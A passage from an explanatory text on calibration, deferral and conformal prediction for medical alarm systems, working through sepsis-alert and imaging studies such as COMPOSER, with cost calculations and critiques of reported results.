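The usual alternative is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which tracks the error rate among accepted answers as the system accepts more of them. It depends only on the order in which the system ranks its answers, so it cannot detect probabilities that are all too high or all too low. Estienne and colleagues compared the scores on existing systems before and after recalibration, which stretches and shifts the raw scores to fit known outcomes. In the columns for errors and ECUAS, a value of 1 means no better than a system that ignores its input:

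| System | Probabilities | Errors | Expected calibration error | Area under risk-coverage curve | ECUAS, n = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Raw | 3.92 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 1.79 |
| Speech | Recalibrated | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.01 |
| News topics | Raw | 0.78 | 0.184 | 0.435 | 1.00 |
| News topics | Recalibrated | 0.38 | 0.036 | 0.172 | 0.71 |
| Photographs | Raw | 0.26 | 0.197 | 0.082 | 0.97 |
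| Photographs | Recalibrated | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.50 |

The raw speech system made almost four times as many errors as a system that ignored its input, yet its calibration error was only 0.018. One of its classes was probably very rare, in which case an average over all cases would hide a serious mistake about the rare ones. The same could happen with sepsis. Recalibrating the speech system removed nearly all its errors. With only two classes, a well-tuned cut-off on the raw scores would have done the same.

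Recalibrating the photograph classifier hardly changed its errors, and the area under the curve got slightly worse. But its ECUAS score improved, falling by almost half, because its probabilities became a much better guide to which answers to accept. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may not suit someone who tunes the cut-off on past cases and doesn't need the probabilities themselves.

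### When the population changes

A classifier is calibrated for a particular population. As in the earlier outbreak example, the stated risks become wrong when the share of septic patients changes. If the hospital moves model A from a ward where 3% of patients have sepsis to one where 1% do, then by the same calculation only about 7.5% of the patients with a stated risk of 20% have sepsis. That risk is too low to justify an alarm, but the model still raises one for each of these patients.

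In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They trained networks on several kinds of data, then tested them on increasingly altered versions of that data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. In a dataset of 37 million online adverts, about a quarter of them positive cases, they replaced more and more of the recorded categories with random ones.

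The methods included ensembles of ten networks, dropout sampling and temperature scaling, the common calibration method that divides all the raw scores by a constant, here fitted to held-out cases. The table gives the expected calibration error across the altered versions of each dataset, as the median followed by the upper quartile:

| Method | Photographs, 10 classes | Photographs, 1,000 classes | Adverts, 2 classes |
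|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127, 0.288 | 0.102, 0.164 | 0.097, 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049, 0.180 | 0.072, 0.129 | 0.113, 0.149 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.034, 0.174 | 0.043, 0.109 | 0.085, 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037, 0.110 | 0.032, 0.053 | 0.100, 0.141 |

Temperature scaling worked well on unaltered and mildly distorted photographs, but its errors grew quickly as the distortions got stronger. Ensembles worked best under strong distortion. Doubling the filters in a single network didn't have the same effect, so the benefit didn't come simply from having more parameters. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the improvement.

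The advert data are the closest of these tests to an alarm, because they have only two classes, but the results were less encouraging. The ensemble was no better calibrated than the ordinary network, and temperature scaling made calibration worse. A predictor that ignored the input and gave every case the base rate of 25% would have a log score of about 0.56, where lower is better. Across the altered versions of the data, the median was 0.79 for the ordinary network, 0.83 with temperature scaling, 0.58 for dropout sampling and 0.55 for the ensemble. Only the ensemble did better than the base-rate predictor, and only slightly. The log score penalises confident errors heavily, so the networks may still have ranked the cases usefully.

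Ovadia and colleagues found that variational inference, which learns a range for each parameter instead of a single value, coped best with rotated and shifted handwritten digits but performed very poorly on the advert data. They also found that better calibration on ordinary test data did not usually mean better calibration after the data shifted. In another test, they trained networks on bacterial DNA from 10 classes and then mixed in DNA from 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

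### A ranking can outlast the probabilities

Some uses need only a ranking of cases from most to least uncertain, which may remain more reliable than the probabilities when the data shift. Maganti (2026, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*) studied a network that marks blood vessels in photographs of the retina, pixel by pixel. Maganti measured uncertainty by running each photograph through the network in six orientations and recording how much each pixel's probability changed. On the original dataset, a wrongly marked pixel had a higher uncertainty than a correctly marked one 88% of the time. On photographs from two other datasets, this figure stayed above 83%, while the overlap between marked and true vessels fell by 6.5 percentage points from about 78%.

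On the original photographs, the best combination of uncertainty measure and selection rule sent a quarter of the pixels to a person, which removed about 80% of the errors. Temperature scaling did not improve this result, and Maganti concludes that calibration is the wrong target for such a system. That conclusion holds if staff always review a fixed share of cases, because then only the ranking of cases matters. An alarm that weighs a loss of 90 against a loss of 10 also requires an estimate of how large the risk is.

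If the network makes more errors on the new photographs, more errors can go undetected even when the ranking is just as good. A cut-off chosen on the old photographs may also select the wrong number of pixels on the new ones. Retinal photographs are mostly background, so part of the good ranking probably comes from large areas where the network is rarely wrong.

### Uncertainty where there are no data

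In real data, nobody knows the true probability for a single input. Grefsrud and colleagues therefore generated two overlapping classes of points from known formulas, so they could compare each estimate with the true probability. They tested four neural-network methods, including an ensemble and dropout sampling, and two Bayesian methods that don't use a network. Almost all the training points lay within about 30 units of the centre, and they also tested the methods on points 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units out.

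With enough training data, all six methods were fairly well calibrated near the centre. Far from the centre, the networks nearly always gave one class a probability close to 1, with an estimated uncertainty close to zero. Averaging over an ensemble rarely helped, because its members usually gave the same class a probability close to 1. A few network settings gave more moderate probabilities far from the centre, but those networks had mostly learned the task badly. One of the two Bayesian methods, a Gaussian process, gave a probability of about 0.5 there, with high uncertainty. The other Bayesian method did the same only with small training sets. Its predictions became more certain as the training set grew, possibly because of numerical errors.

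The average calibration scores barely reflected these failures, since few test points lay at the edge of the data. In one of the two main datasets, a separate calibration test at the edge would have favoured the networks, even though they showed no uncertainty at any distance from the data. Their probabilities at the edge matched the true ones almost perfectly, while those of the more cautious Bayesian methods were too close to 0.5. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from such simple data, and they tested only a few of the available methods.

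They also give a mathematical reason why checks near the data say little about behavior far from it. Their example amounts to Arora and colleagues' formula with 0.5 in place of the base rate. If s of the N past patients most like a new one had the event, the new patient's estimated risk is

(s + a) / (N + 2a),

where a sets the strength of the pull towards 0.5. Setting a to 0 gives the observed frequency, which is the only version without systematic error. But after a single patient who had the event, it puts the next patient's risk at 100% with no uncertainty. Setting a to 1 gives two-thirds, as for the coin of unknown bias after one head.

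Checking the estimates for patients with many similar cases cannot show which value of a is right, because a barely affects those estimates. It determines the estimate when there are almost no similar patients, but then there are too few outcomes to check the estimate against. An alarm system needs its uncertainty estimates most for these unfamiliar patients, so nobody can test the estimates that matter most. More elaborate methods have the same problem, because their estimates also depend mostly on assumptions when data are scarce.

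A bound that Simeone uses shows how slowly evidence removes the doubt. It makes no assumptions about the model, only that the similar patients are a random sample. With two classes, the observed frequency is within a distance r of the true risk at least 95% of the time, where

r = √[(2 ln 2 + ln 20) / (2N)].

This comes to 47 percentage points with 10 similar patients, 15 with 100 and 5 with 1,000. If 3% of the similar patients had sepsis, the hospital would need about 450 of them before it could use the bound to rule out a risk above 10%. Sharper calculations for rare events need fewer similar patients, but all calculations need some.

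Hospitals can still catch common shifts by following up their alarms. After the move to the new ward, model A's probabilities imply that 20 of its first 100 alarms will be correct, but only 7 or 8 will be, a gap that chance would rarely produce. At the San Diego departments' rate of 235 alerts a month, collecting 100 alarms would take about two weeks. But if an unusual kind of patient arrives only twice a year, the hospital will have just 20 outcomes after a decade, and the bound will give the risk only to within 33 percentage points.

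## Deferring, or asking for more information

Besides raising an alarm or staying silent, an alarm system can defer, which means passing the case to a person, a better model or a further test. COMPOSER defers when a patient's data look unfamiliar, and some breast-screening software passes unclear mammograms to radiologists. Deferral takes staff time, causes delay and sometimes requires paying for a test. We write d for the total loss from deferring, in the same units as the 90 for a missed event and the 10 for a false alarm.

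### Two thresholds instead of one

Suppose that whoever takes over a deferred case always reaches the right answer, so deferring costs d whether or not the event is present. If p is the probability of the event, the comparison goes as follows:

1. Deferring is cheaper than silence when d is less than C_FN × p, so when p is above d/C_FN.
2. Deferring is cheaper than an alarm when d is less than C_FP × (1 − p), so when p is below 1 − d/C_FP.
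3. Some value of p satisfies both conditions only if d is less than C_FP × C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN).

With d = 3, the system stays silent below 3/90 = 0.033, raises the alarm above 1 − 3/10 = 0.70, and defers in between. The limit in step 3 is 900/100 = 9, the expected cost of either an alarm or silence at the old threshold of 0.1. The expected cost of deciding immediately is highest at that threshold.

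| Cost of deferring | Silence below | Alarm above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.067 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.089 | 0.20 |
| 9 or more | 0.10 | 0.10 |

*On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* (Franc and Prusa, 2019) traces this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by Chow, which treated all errors as equally bad. Later researchers extended it to cases where some errors are worse than others.

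Deferral can reduce both false alarms and missed events. If the probabilities are calibrated and d is 3, at least 70% of alarms will be correct, and at most 3.3% of the patients for whom the system stays silent will have the event. For the five patients used earlier to compare thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, the expected cost falls from 28.5 to 13.8, but four of the five are referred to a person.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Simeone notes that designers can assign a deferral either a fixed penalty or the loss from the final decision. Suppose a review adds a loss of 2, and the reviewer misses 10% of events and raises a false alarm for 5% of the other patients. The expected loss from deferring is then 2.5 + 8.5p. The lower threshold barely changes, to 0.031, but the upper one drops from 0.70 to 0.41, because sending a patient who is probably ill to a fallible reviewer risks a miss.

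Many systems instead defer the cases with the highest entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which peaks at a probability of 0.5. That is sensible when all errors are equally bad, but not with costs of 90 and 10:

| Probability of event | Expected cost of acting now | Saved by deferring at d = 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 0.47 |
| 0.30 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 0.88 |
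| 0.50 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.72 |

An entropy rule would defer the patient at 0.80 before the patient at 0.10, although review wastes 1 on the first and saves 6 on the second.

A hospital that can't assign a value to d can instead limit the average loss on the cases the system decides itself, and let it decide as many as possible within that limit. Franc and Prusa proved that the best rule still defers the cases with the highest expected loss. As with a single threshold, it is enough to rank the cases correctly by expected loss and tune the cut-off.

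### Overlapping classes and unfamiliar inputs

A stated risk of 30% can reflect outcome randomness, where the classes overlap, or a lack of similar patients in the training data. Chow's rule treats the two cases alike, but they call for different next steps:

| Next step | If the classes overlap | If the input is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the measurement | Helps only if noise is blurring the classes | Can expose a loose cable or a typing error |
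| Order a different test | Helps | Helps if staff can interpret it for such a patient |
| Run another model trained on the same data | Rarely helps | Rarely helps, as both may extrapolate badly |
| Ask an expert | Helps if the expert has extra information | Helps if the expert has seen similar cases |
| Collect more training data | Does not help | Helps with similar patients in future |

The value of a test also depends on the patient's probability of sepsis before the test. Suppose a test detects 90% of sepsis cases and correctly rules out sepsis in 90% of other patients, with errors unrelated to the original measurements. For a patient with a 20% probability of sepsis, an immediate alarm has an expected loss of 8. Testing first and acting on the result reduces this to 2.6, so the test is worthwhile if running it adds a loss of less than 5.4. For a patient with a 2% probability, testing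 reduces the expected loss only from 1.8 to 1.2.

Franc and Prusa wrote in 2019 that most deferral methods, including their own, dealt only with outcome randomness. A method that measures only model disagreement misses outcome randomness. This may have contributed to a failure that Sunitha and Vellingiri (2026) reported in *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification*. They trained a network on images of lung tissue, divided equally between benign tissue and two cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The network almost never confused cancer with benign tissue. Nearly all its errors were between the two cancers, which can look so alike that pathologists also disagree.

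Sunitha and Vellingiri used dropout sampling and measured how much the class probabilities varied from run to run, expecting more variation when the network was wrong. On 2,250 test images, the average standard deviation was 0.0261 for the 114 wrong answers and 0.0269 for the 2,136 right ones. Deferring the images with the most variation would have removed errors no faster than deferring images at random. They withdrew an earlier claim that the measure could guide referrals.

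They attribute this to the training methods, which discouraged confident answers on easy and hard images alike, and to dropout that changed the network too little for the runs to differ much. The overlap between the cancers may also contribute, because where two classes look the same, every plausible model may give a probability near one half, leaving no disagreement to measure. The entropy of the averaged probability would be high in those cases, and Sunitha and Vellingiri recommend trying it. A pathologist might also struggle with the same slide, but a stain that reveals the proteins in a tumour would add information.

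The dataset is a weak test. Its creators made the 15,000 lung images by altering a smaller set of originals, so the test set may contain near-copies of training images.

### How conformal prediction builds a set of classes

A system can also base its decision to defer on a prediction set, the list of classes described earlier. Conformal prediction builds such sets from any classifier's output. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe the standard recipe, which for sets that contain the true class 90% of the time works like this:

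1. Engineers hold out some labelled cases that the classifier did not train on, say 99.
2. They give each case a strangeness score, which is higher when the true class seemed less likely. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90 as the cut-off.
4. For a new case, the program works out the score that each class would have if it were the true one. Every class with a score at or below the cut-off goes into the set.

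Suppose the patients are hard to classify and the cut-off is 0.7. The set then includes every class with a probability of at least 0.3. A patient with a 10% risk of sepsis gets the set "no sepsis", and one with a 90% risk gets the set "sepsis". A patient with a 40% risk gets both classes, which is a natural signal to defer.

The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 held-out patients, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds for any classifier, though a bad one usually produces larger and less useful sets.

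### What the promise covers

The 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the prediction sets contain the true class, is an average over cases like the held-out ones. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorised 90% of a population and learned nothing about the rest. Its sets can reach 90% coverage while failing on every person it has not seen before.

Rare events make this worse. If 3% of patients have sepsis, giving everyone the set "no sepsis" achieves 97% coverage and misses every case. Guaranteeing 90% coverage for every possible input would solve the problem, but Zhou and colleagues explain that this generally requires strong assumptions or sets too large to be useful.

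A practical compromise is to guarantee coverage within groups chosen in advance. For an alarm, the most useful groups are patients with and without the event. If engineers choose the cut-off for "sepsis" using only held-out patients who had sepsis, at least 90% of future septic patients will have "sepsis" in their set, and so trigger an alarm or a deferral. This requires at least nine held-out septic patients, or about 300 patients in total if 3% have sepsis. With fewer than nine, the method puts "sepsis" in everyone's set.

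The classifier's training data can come from any population, but the held-out cases must come from the population in which the system will be used. If distribution shift later changes that population, the coverage guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the prediction sets contain the correct diagnosis for 92% of patients without sepsis and 40% of patients with it. When 3% of patients have sepsis, overall coverage is just over 90%. If an outbreak raises that share to 20%, overall coverage falls to 82%, even though coverage within each group is unchanged.

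Zhou and colleagues propose collecting a few labelled cases from the new population and using some of them to train a second model, which predicts whether the old classifier is right about a given case. With two classes, this prediction directly gives a new probability. If the old classifier's answer is "no sepsis" and the second model gives that answer a 60% chance of being right, the revised risk of sepsis is 40%. They use the remaining labelled cases to set the cut-off. The method preserves the guarantee of average coverage in the new population, and in their experiments it substantially improved coverage of the cases that were hardest for the old classifier.

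### Acting on the worst case in the set

A prediction set contains no probabilities, so a hospital can't use it to calculate an expected cost. If it wants a cost that it can count on with 95% probability, it can instead use Simeone's worst-case rule and pick the action whose worst cost within the set is lowest:

| Prediction set | Worst cost of silence | Worst cost of alarm | Cost of deferring | Choice |
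|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sepsis | 0 | 10 | 3 | Silence |
| Sepsis | 90 | 0 | 3 | Alarm |
| Both | 90 | 10 | 3 | Defer |

The guarantee holds because, whenever the set contains the true class, the actual loss can't exceed the largest loss for any class in the set. The set contains the true class with a probability of at least 95%, so the loss stays within that limit at least 95% of the time. Simeone also proves that, if the set is chosen well, no other method could guarantee the hospital a smaller loss.

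The guarantee doesn't account for the cost of leaving a class out of the set. For a patient with a 4.5% risk, the set "no sepsis" meets the 95% requirement, so the system raises no alarm. This has an expected cost of 4.05, compared with 3 for deferring. At a risk of 80%, the set has to include both classes, so the system defers, although an alarm would have an expected cost of only 2. Raising the requirement to 96.7% would reproduce Chow's lower threshold of 3.3%, but the system would then defer up to a risk of 96.7% instead of 70%.

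The proof also requires the 95% guarantee to hold for the individual patient, but conformal prediction provides it only on average. Simeone cites work showing a similar result for a decision-maker whose goal is also an average over patients.

### Accuracy on the cases that remain

Studies of deferral usually sort the test cases by uncertainty, remove the most uncertain ones step by step, and plot a selective prediction curve, which shows performance on the remaining cases against the share that remains. Researchers also call this share "coverage", but it is unrelated to the coverage of a prediction set. If uncertainty tends to be higher for misclassified cases, accuracy on the remaining cases rises as the system defers more.

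In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) obtained such a curve for images from inside the digestive tract. They trained an ensemble of five networks on 837 images of one resolution to spot abnormal findings, such as polyps and inflammation, then tested it on 5,909 images of other resolutions. Accuracy was 68.3% on all the test images, and 85.2% on those left after they set aside the 75% with the highest entropy.

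The gain looks much smaller when measured by the number of errors removed. The ensemble made about 1,870 errors, about 1,650 of them on deferred images. Deferring three-quarters of the images therefore removed 88% of the errors, whereas deferring three-quarters at random would have removed 75%. The ensemble had classified about 63% of the deferred images correctly.

Most of the remaining errors were also missed abnormalities, the more dangerous kind. Among the retained images, specificity was 98.5%, but sensitivity was only 61%, compared with 42% or 46% on all the images (the paper gives both figures). This implies roughly 200 missed abnormalities and 14 false alarms among 1,477 images. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues conclude that deferral reliably picks out normal images, but about 18% of the retained images that the ensemble classified as normal were abnormal. If each missed abnormality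 counts as a loss of 90 and each false alarm as a loss of 10, accepting the ensemble's answers on the retained images gives a total loss of about 18,500, while flagging all of them as abnormal gives about 9,500.

Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues warn that accuracy on retained cases cannot be compared with accuracy on all cases, because the retained cases are easier to tell apart. They add that experts would have to find most of the remaining abnormalities among the deferred images. Recalibration corrected the probabilities but did not improve how well the model ranked abnormal images above normal ones.

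A model trained and tested on a random mix of all the resolutions was 96.6% accurate, and the most certain quarter of its predictions contained no errors. Deferral therefore worked better in this easier test, where it was needed less, although the small training set in the harder test may explain part of the difference.

By contrast, the system in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* withheld only 18 of 1,000 answers, 12 of which were wrong.

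| Test | Cases deferred | Errors among all cases | Errors among deferred cases | Share of all errors deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy, new resolutions | 75% | 32% | 37% | 88% |
| Endoscopy, random mix | 75% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 100% |
| Brain scans | 1.8% | 3.4% | 67% | 35% |

The brain-scan system made far better use of reviewers' time, but it still issued 22 of its 34 wrong answers, so accuracy rose only from 96.6% to 97.8%.

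### When the remaining answers get worse

Deferral can lower performance on the cases that remain. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that detect 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records, chest X-rays or both. They measured how often a model ranked a patient with a condition above one without it, first on all cases and then averaged along the selective prediction curve, which tracks this score as the model defers more cases. For all five standard models, the average was lower than the score on all cases (70.5% compared with 73.9% for the best model).

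The cause was that the models often ruled out rare conditions with high confidence in patients who had them. Those errors were not sent to reviewers, while uncertain but correct answers were. The best model's overall calibration error was only about 2%, which hid the problem. Giving more weight to rare conditions in training raised the average along the curve from 70.5% to 76.4%, although the calibration error more than doubled.

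Deferral can reduce total cost even when performance declines on the remaining cases. Model A, described earlier, raised the alarm for 100 patients with a 20% risk and raised none for 900 with a 1.1% risk. If it defers the 100 patients instead, its sensitivity on the remaining 900 is zero, because it misses all ten of their sepsis cases. Its accuracy rises from 91% on all patients to 98.9% on the remaining 900. Neither figure measures the hospital's total cost, which falls from 1,700 to 1,200 if each review costs 3.

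Better measures of uncertainty should improve deferral. In *DEGRE*, Hong (2026) trained a small network to recognise an ensemble's errors from its average confidence and the disagreement among its members. Across twelve sets of medical images, this reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of 68% compared with a standard ensemble. A network trained on past errors may need retraining when the data shift.

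### Chest X-rays

Yesil's *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (2026), published in November on a medical news site, reports that software which declines to judge unclear chest X-rays makes up to a third fewer errors. The article describes a study in *Scientific Reports* that appears to be the final version of a manuscript by Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, which has the same type of network, entropy rule and three collections of X-rays.

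The results in the 2025 version were mixed. The network looked for four findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, and deferred an X-ray only if it was uncertain about all four, so it kept a doubtful answer on one finding if it was confident that another was absent. The network got better at ranking X-rays with a finding above those without it in eight of the twelve combinations of finding and collection, and worse in the other four. The largest fall was from 73.3% to 68.0%, for a finding in the NIH collection where the network had deferred 43% of cases.

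The revised version decides separately for each finding whether to give a prediction. ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms* (2026), a project page for the revision, reports improvements for all four findings in the NIH collection when the network gives predictions 70% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose by 0.04 to 0.09. Yesil gives the final gains as 0.07 to 0.09, which cut the balanced error by 25% to 36%. The benefit also appeared in the other two collections, and when the network was tested on a collection it had not trained on. This is stronger evidence than the 2025 version offered, but the "third fewer errors" applies only to the 70% of findings for which the network gave a prediction, and most of the error remained among those.

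### The work that deferral creates

Radiologists would still have to judge the other 30% of findings. Each X-ray has four findings, so radiologists would need to look at 30% of the X-rays if the deferrals always fell on the same images, and 76% (1 − 0.7⁴) if they fell independently. In the endoscopy test, the software would have handled 1,477 images and left 4,432 for experts to review.

Reviewers' workload is also hard to predict. In 2025, Aperstein and colleagues chose cut-offs intended to defer no more than a set share of cases, 25% by default. On test images, the share deferred ranged from 1% to 3% in one collection, 15% to 36% in another, and 25% to 46% in the NIH collection. A hospital that switched to a new scanner could suddenly overload its reviewers. Lechuga López and colleagues point out that an underconfident model adds to the workload by deferring cases that the model would have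 classified correctly.

A hospital with a fixed number of reviewers can raise d until they have time for every deferred case. Raising it from 3 to 6 narrows the range of deferred risks from 0.033–0.70 to 0.067–0.40. Patients near the original alarm threshold of 0.1 are the last to lose their review, because reviewing them reduces expected loss the most.

A queue also makes each deferral worse, particularly for patients who are ill. Suppose waiting for a reviewer adds a loss of 20 if the patient has sepsis and nothing otherwise, so that the expected loss from deferring is 3 + 20p, where p is the probability of sepsis. Deferral is then the best choice only when p is between 0.043 and 0.23. The system should now raise an alarm for patients with a risk between 0.23 and 0.70, whom it would have deferred if reviewers were free at once.

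## Evidence from sepsis alerts and breast screening

COMPOSER, a sepsis alarm, and Vara MG, a program that reads mammograms, both leave some cases undecided, and researchers have tested each on hundreds of thousands of patients. The results are mostly favourable, but most of the studies changed several things at once, so the improvements may not come from how the systems handle uncertainty.

### How COMPOSER marks a patient as unfamiliar

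To decide whether a patient is too unfamiliar to score, COMPOSER uses a form of conformal prediction that doesn't list possible diagnoses. Shashikumar and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The network condenses the patient's data for that hour into 40 numbers.
2. The program compares these numbers with two stored sets of training examples, one from septic patients and one from non-septic patients.
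3. For each set, it works out what share of the stored examples are at least as unusual as the new patient.
4. If that share is 5% or less for both sets, the program labels the hour "indeterminate" and gives no score. Otherwise, the network calculates the risk as usual.

If the stored examples were a random sample of past patients, the check would reject no more than about 5% of similar new patients. COMPOSER rejected about a quarter of the hours from non-septic patients in intensive care and 15% in emergency departments, probably because the developers selected the stored examples. They excluded examples with too many missing measurements and those where the network's score was too far wrong, such as non-septic patients with very high scores. The label can therefore apply to a patient who resembles past false alarms, as well as to one who resembles nobody in the training data.

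An indeterminate hour produces no alarm, so unless staff follow it up, this kind of deferral has the same effect as deciding not to raise one. On average, that was the right decision. In intensive care, the check rejected about 13% of septic hours, half the rate for non-septic hours. If 3% of all hours are septic, only about 1.5% of rejected hours are septic, well below an alarm threshold of 10%. Few septic patients had all their hours rejected; the figure was 1.1% in the middle of the range across the study's six patient groups.

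Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low score. They suggest sorting these results by risk score and by how much data is missing, so that some of them prompt staff to order more tests.

### Fewer false alarms, but hardly more reliable ones

The team trained COMPOSER on patients in San Diego and tested it at Emory University Hospital, alongside a plain neural network with the same number of inputs. In Emory's intensive care units, the plain network produced 0.296 false alarms per patient-hour and COMPOSER 0.043. In a 20-bed unit, COMPOSER would reduce false alarms from about 142 a day to 21. But the positive predictive value rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%.

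These figures can't all describe the same set of alarms. The researchers set both models' thresholds to catch 80% of septic hours, so the two models should raise similar numbers of correct alarms. If the number of correct alarms stayed the same while false alarms fell by 85%, the positive predictive value would rise from 23% to about 67%.

The reported specificities don't fit either. About 3% of hours were septic. The last column below shows the positive predictive value that follows from each specificity at that rate, assuming the plain network caught 80% of those hours.

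| Emory patients | False alarms per patient-hour | Specificity | Reported positive predictive value | Implied by specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, plain network | 0.296 | 67.0% | 23.0% | 7% |
| Intensive care, COMPOSER | 0.043 | 90.7% | 24.3% | 21% |
| Emergency, plain network | 0.172 | 82.1% | 13.0% | 11% |
| Emergency, COMPOSER | 0.038 | 94.7% | 13.4% | 27% |

The most likely explanation is that the researchers applied a rule to some of their results that silences the model for six hours after each alarm. Under that rule, patients in Emory's intensive care units, who contributed 41 hours each on average, could set off at most about 0.19 alarms per hour. The plain network's 0.296 is above that limit, so it must come from a count without silencing. If the predictive values come from a count with silencing, a long run of false alarms for one patient would shrink to a few,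 which would raise the plain network's figure most. Runs of correct alarms would shrink too, which could explain COMPOSER's low figure in the emergency department. This is only a guess, because the researchers label the predictive values as hourly.

If the guess is right, much of COMPOSER's advantage is fewer repeat alarms for the same patients. A hospital could get much of that benefit by silencing each patient's alarm for a few hours after it sounds.

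A comparison of COMPOSER with the Epic alert in San Diego also gave mixed results. In intensive care, COMPOSER cut false alarms from 0.132 to 0.029 per patient-hour. In the emergency department, the rates were almost equal, at 0.050 and 0.047, but COMPOSER caught 80% of septic hours, while the Epic alert caught only about half, judging by its other published figures.

### What else differed between the two networks

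The check for unfamiliar patients was not the only difference between COMPOSER and the plain network. COMPOSER also gives less weight to old measurements. It first rescales each measurement so that 0 is the average, then multiplies it by

2 × [1 − 1/(1 + e^(−α²t/24))],

where t is the number of hours since staff took the measurement and α is a number learned for each type of measurement. A new result has a weight of 1. If α is 1, which is its starting value, a day-old result has a weight of 0.54 and a three-day-old result 0.09, so old results fade towards the average. The aim was to use the timing of tests without letting the network treat frequent testing as a sign of illness, since testing habits differ between hospitals. That alone could reduce false alarms at a new hospital. COMPOSER's training also involved a domain classifier, a component that developers normally use to make a model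 less sensitive to differences between datasets.

The published rates do not establish how much of COMPOSER's improvement came from the check. In Emory's intensive care units, the plain network gave false alarms in 33% of non-septic hours, compared with 9.3% for COMPOSER. Suppose the check had been added to the plain network and rejected a quarter of all non-septic hours. If every rejected hour would otherwise have had a false alarm, the rate would fall to 8%, and the check could explain the whole improvement. If the rejected hours were no more likely than others to have one, the rate would fall only to 25%, and most of the improvement would have to come from the other changes.

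An ablation that removed only COMPOSER's check would show how much the check contributes. The paper instead compares COMPOSER with the plain network, a model based on six vital signs, and the Epic alert.

### Deaths before and after the alert

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 septic patients from the 23 months before the alert went live in the two San Diego emergency departments with 1,152 from the five months after. The share who died in hospital fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. This difference could easily be due to chance, since a simple comparison of the two percentages gives a 95% interval from a fall of 2.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.1.

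The paper's main result is a larger fall of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives saved. This is the difference between the actual death rate of 9.5% and the 11.4% forecast without the alert. The researchers made the forecast by fitting a statistical model to the monthly death rates before the change, allowing for trends, the season, COVID-19, how busy the departments were, and the patients' age and health. The 95% interval for the reduction was 0.3 to 3.5 points.

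More than half of the estimated effect is therefore a predicted rise in deaths that didn't happen. Some rise was plausible, because the five months included winter, when septic patients tend to do worse. But the model was fitted to only 23 monthly figures, some of them from the height of the pandemic. Both departments introduced the alert at the same time, so there was no comparison group without it over the same months. The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

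The alert may also have changed who counted as septic. The study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt doctors to order both. If doctors began treating some milder cases this way, the death rate would fall even if the alert saved no one. The number of septic patients rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, which fits this explanation but could also be a winter increase. But the patients' organ-failure scores and blood lactate when sepsis began were the same in both periods, which suggests that the two groups were about equally ill.

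The evidence that care improved is stronger. The share of patients who received all the recommended early treatments and tests rose from 48.3% to 53.4%. The forecast without the alert was 48.4%, almost the same as the starting share, so this result doesn't depend on a predicted change.

Patients also received antibiotics sooner when the nurse replied that they would notify a doctor. For a typical 80-year-old man, the estimated time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse gave that reply and 14.5 hours if the nurse replied "no infection suspected". But nurses presumably chose the first reply for patients who seemed more likely to have an infection, and doctors would have treated those patients sooner anyway.

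The researchers did not measure what happened to patients who set off the alarm but didn't have sepsis, so the study gives no estimate of the harm from false alarms. Some of these patients may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

UC San Diego Health (2024) lists the National Institutes of Health, the National Library of Medicine and the university's Jacobs Center for Health Innovation as funders. It also discloses that four of the authors founded Healcisio, a company that aims to sell decision-support tools. Each of the three COMPOSER papers discussed here has a Healcisio founder among its authors. In *COMPOSER-LLM*, a post about the later version of the system, the developers say they received more than $10 million in federal grants over five years for the original.

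### Reading the notes in doubtful cases

The third COMPOSER paper deals with patients whose scores are close to the threshold. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, describe a version called COMPOSER-LLM. It raises an alarm if the score is above 0.75 and stays silent if it is below 0.5. In between, a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, reads the doctors' notes:

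1. The language model looks for about 50 signs and test results, such as fever, low blood pressure or fluid in the lungs. It checks for each one three times, and the program takes the majority answer.
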